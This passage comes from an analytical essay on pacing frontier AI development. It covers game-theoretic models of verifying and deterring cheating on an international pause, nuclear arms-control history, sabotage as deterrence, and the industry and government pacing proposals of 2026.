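The gap in capability is the same in every row, but the time needed to close it shrinks because both countries keep installing chips during the pause. A programme that starts later therefore starts with more computing power, so inspectors have to get faster or the pause has to end sooner. Limiting new chips as well would presumably make the time shrink more slowly. Closely matched rivals have less time to begin with. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so the eight-month system would be too slow from the first day.

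Inspections can deter cheating even if they would not always catch it. In the same example, a country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1 if its rival catches it in time and both go back to racing. If p is the chance of being caught in time, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2p, which is no better than complying once p reaches about 32 per cent. At that threshold, a country that cheated anyway, through bad judgement or a different view of the payoffs, would still succeed about 68 per cent of the time.

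As the available time shrinks, the countries have to pay for more monitoring to keep p at that level. With Gan's numbers and an instant response, the cost exceeds the agreement's benefit after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. Gan chose these payoffs and costs for illustration, so the results show how the parts of the model interact, not how long a treaty would last.

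The threat to restart also has to be believable. When Gan uses the much higher risks of his own scenario, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather let the follower cheat than race. No amount of monitoring can deter cheating at that point. Racing becomes safe enough for the threat to work only after about six months of safety research.

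All of this assumes that catching up with a paused rival is decisive. In the main example, catching up doesn't win the race, because the leader still finishes first even if it waits out a full 36-month pause. A temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it, for instance to disable the leader's weapons. If a side that cheated would need much longer to gain a decisive advantage, slower inspection would be enough.

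### Checking compliance without revealing who is ahead

Suppose a treaty forbids laboratories from using more than 10,000 chips in one training run. Inspectors could confirm that two rivals are both within the limit without telling either how good the other's algorithms are. Publishing each laboratory's test scores would show who was ahead, but not whether anyone had broken the rule.

Reporting breaches deters cheating if the other competitors can still respond. Reporting who is ahead can make rivals more or less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues found in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that publishing capabilities increases the danger when a race is very decisive, because rivals may learn that they are nearly level. It can also show a laggard which laboratory to steal from. Even reporting compliance can delay it, since Fudenberg and Koh found that firms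 may put off stopping when they expect prompt proof that a rival has stopped.

Governments have long worried about what inspectors might learn. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. The best inspection system for a race would therefore reveal little more than whether each side is complying. Inspectors whom both sides trust could see the details and keep them secret.

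A rule about chips or electricity suits such a system better than a rule about capability. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and they consider current tests of its abilities imprecise and often wrong. But a limit on chips becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve, because the same chips then produce more capable AI. Keeping the limit at the right level requires knowing how good the algorithms have become, which is the information laboratories most want to hide.

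### The Baruch Plan and the test bans

The negotiations over the Baruch Plan, described earlier, failed partly because neither side would take the first step. The plan grew out of a report that the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal oversaw in the spring of 1946. The report expressed doubt that inspectors could police atomic plants in national hands, so it proposed that an international authority run its own plants, spread among several countries. If a government seized one, the others would have a clear warning and some time to act.

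Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations that June, with American disarmament as the last of several stages. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban the bomb, destroy their stocks within three months and work out controls separately.

Either order left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its own project while the Americans still had a monopoly. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its few bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were building. Smaller, matched steps might have reduced the exposure. But American scientists would have known how to build a bomb whatever the order, and Stalin had started a crash programme the previous August, so probably no sequence would have satisfied him.

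Nuclear powers made more progress on banning tests, because a test in the open air is very hard to hide. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing without a treaty or inspectors. The Soviet Union prepared in secret to resume, but other countries knew almost at once when it began testing again in September 1961. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks, but took until April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union resumed, to test in the atmosphere again. It did not lose the arms race because of this delay, since one series of tests could not give the Soviet Union a decisive lead.

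The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could check from outside the other's borders. Aircraft could collect fallout that drifted across borders, for example. Small underground explosions looked much like earthquakes on the instruments of the time, so the United States asked for about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union feared spying and would accept no more than three. The negotiators left underground tests out, and the United States conducted more than half of its nuclear tests after the treaty.

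Detection later improved, and the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 picked up all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. Easy detection makes an agreement possible, but it does not ensure that governments will accept one. The treaty never entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States, did not ratify it.

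AI development resembles underground nuclear tests more than atmospheric ones. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are serving customers or training a more powerful system. Countries that refused inspections could probably agree only to limit buildings, power and chips, and laboratories would then compete in whatever the limits left out.

### Sabotage as a substitute for a treaty

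If countries cannot agree on inspections, each might restrain the other by threatening to wreck its projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*. A state that saw a rival getting close to dominance would first spy on the project, then sabotage its training runs with cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Knowing this, each side would hold back. The paper argues that the major powers are already more or less in this position, and that they should make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

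Sabotage could shorten the response time in the timing condition. A country that discovers cheating can stop the cheater directly instead of restarting its own programme and catching up. It can also do this without a court or international authority.

It still needs early detection, which is the first difficulty. A missile launch is a single visible event, but an AI project may cross the dangerous line through a better algorithm that no satellite can see. A country that fears attack also has strong reason to disperse its computers, bury them or conceal its progress, which makes detection harder. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point that advances in technology can make deterrence temporary.

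The threat may also be hard to believe. Suppose a country would lose 100 units if its rival won and 1,000 if there were a war, and an attack would have a 60 per cent chance of preventing the rival's victory. The attack has an expected benefit of 60, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of war by less than 6 percentage points. A government could hardly be sure the added risk was that low if both countries had nuclear weapons. A cyberattack is less likely to start a war, but it may delay the rival by only a few weeks.

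The most serious objection to enforcing limits by threat of sabotage is the risk of mistakes. Rendall and colleagues warn that governments will probably disagree about how AI affects the balance of power, and that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, can make states quick to attack in a crisis. A harmless research project that looked alarming from outside could then start a war, whereas a treaty with inspectors gives an accused country a way to prove its innocence.

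### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) quotes its claim that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. The blogger thezvi strongly endorses the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and also reads it as preparation for later coordination.

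Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that his company had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The number of signatures later passed 1,300. The letter sets no limits, so it does not slow the race. But the preparation matters because of the timing condition. Inspectors and reliable measurements take time to develop, and an agreement that begins without them would start with a long detection lag.

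Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on 12 September. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working within AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Outside evaluators could reveal a company's hidden models much sooner than its rivals would otherwise discover them. But the two companies have not yet agreed on a pace for the evaluators to check.

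On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
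4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's analysis a laboratory gains as much from hurrying as before. Audits could still lower the danger if they led companies to spend more on safety, within the limits shown in the earlier table. If they made safety research more productive instead, faster racing would cancel 26 to 34 per cent of the improvement. The signatories expect that governments may later write the four layers into law. Gan replies that such a law would make the controls compulsory but still let each company set its own pace.

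Gan assesses only the incentives, not how well the audits would work, and the companies need not publish the results. Auditors already familiar with the laboratories could also check a speed limit if governments later adopted one. That may turn out to be the accord's main contribution to pacing.

Four days before the signing, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The next exchange is due by November. Reuters reported that China's government calls it simply an AI dialogue. The two governments have not announced any limits so far. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using these talks to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. A direct channel could also prevent a laboratory accident from being mistaken for an attack.

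No government yet backs the proposals that would limit speed directly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting the size of training runs and dangerous research. Under "Plan A", from the AI Futures Project, the two countries would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matched the best human experts, and resume in 2040.

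| Proposal | Limit on speed | Status in early October 2026 | Means of finding a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | None | Request to the American government | Tools still to develop |
| Amodei's essay | Industry coordination, with no agreed pace | Two companies promise to admit evaluators | Evaluators inside companies |
| White House Accord | None | Six companies have signed, voluntarily | Auditors, but with no speed limit to check |
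| US–China dialogue | None | Talks announced | A channel for reporting incidents |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Restrictions on training and research | Proposal only | Verification of training and research |
| Plan A | A five-year pause | Proposal only | Chip counts, audits and approved training sites |

Plan A comes closest to meeting the timing condition, because inspectors would count chips, and laboratories could train models only in audited data centres. But its five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 19 months an agreement lasts in Gan's main example. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that cooperation would be worth more to both countries if they also had to do the same amount of safety research during the pause, and the agreement could then last about 25 months. A five-year pause would also need cheaper monitoring, faster responses or slower growth in computing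 power.

Plan A would also make research transparent, which would reveal who is ahead as well as whether each country is complying. Knowing who is ahead may do little harm while both countries are paused, but it could matter a great deal just before the restart, when each would know exactly how close the other was.

### Cartels and incumbents

A pact between rival companies to slow down may look like a cartel, and the meetings it requires could help them fix prices or keep out newcomers. Gan distinguishes safety standards and limits on research from agreements on prices or output, which would remain illegal, but he does not claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless. A common rule would leave laboratories more computing power for customers, but customers would wait longer for improvements. His model contains no prices, so it cannot show whether customers would gain overall.

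Governments could avoid much of this problem by setting the limit themselves. Companies would then obey a law instead of making a private agreement, and officials would answer to voters for the delay. Companies could still give technical advice in public, where their competitors and customers could object.

The second objection is that the leading companies want limits in order to protect their position. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow among critics who warn that government intervention could mainly preserve the incumbents' profits. This suspicion is reasonable, because a rule that slows everyone equally keeps the leader in front, and an established company can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a new one can.

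A limit that applies only at the frontier can let followers catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the leader waits while a follower continues at full speed until it catches up. Regulators could achieve something similar by exempting any developer whose systems are well behind the most advanced ones. A leading company that supported such a rule would be giving up its lead, so its support would be better evidence of sincerity than support for an equal slowdown.

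But helping followers catch up may make the race more dangerous. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, when better performance makes safety much harder, narrowing the gap between rivals leads them to cut corners. A large enough subsidy to a single developer makes disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can be careful without losing the race. A regulator who acted on that result would create the monopoly that the critics fear, and would have to trust its owner with the whole prize.
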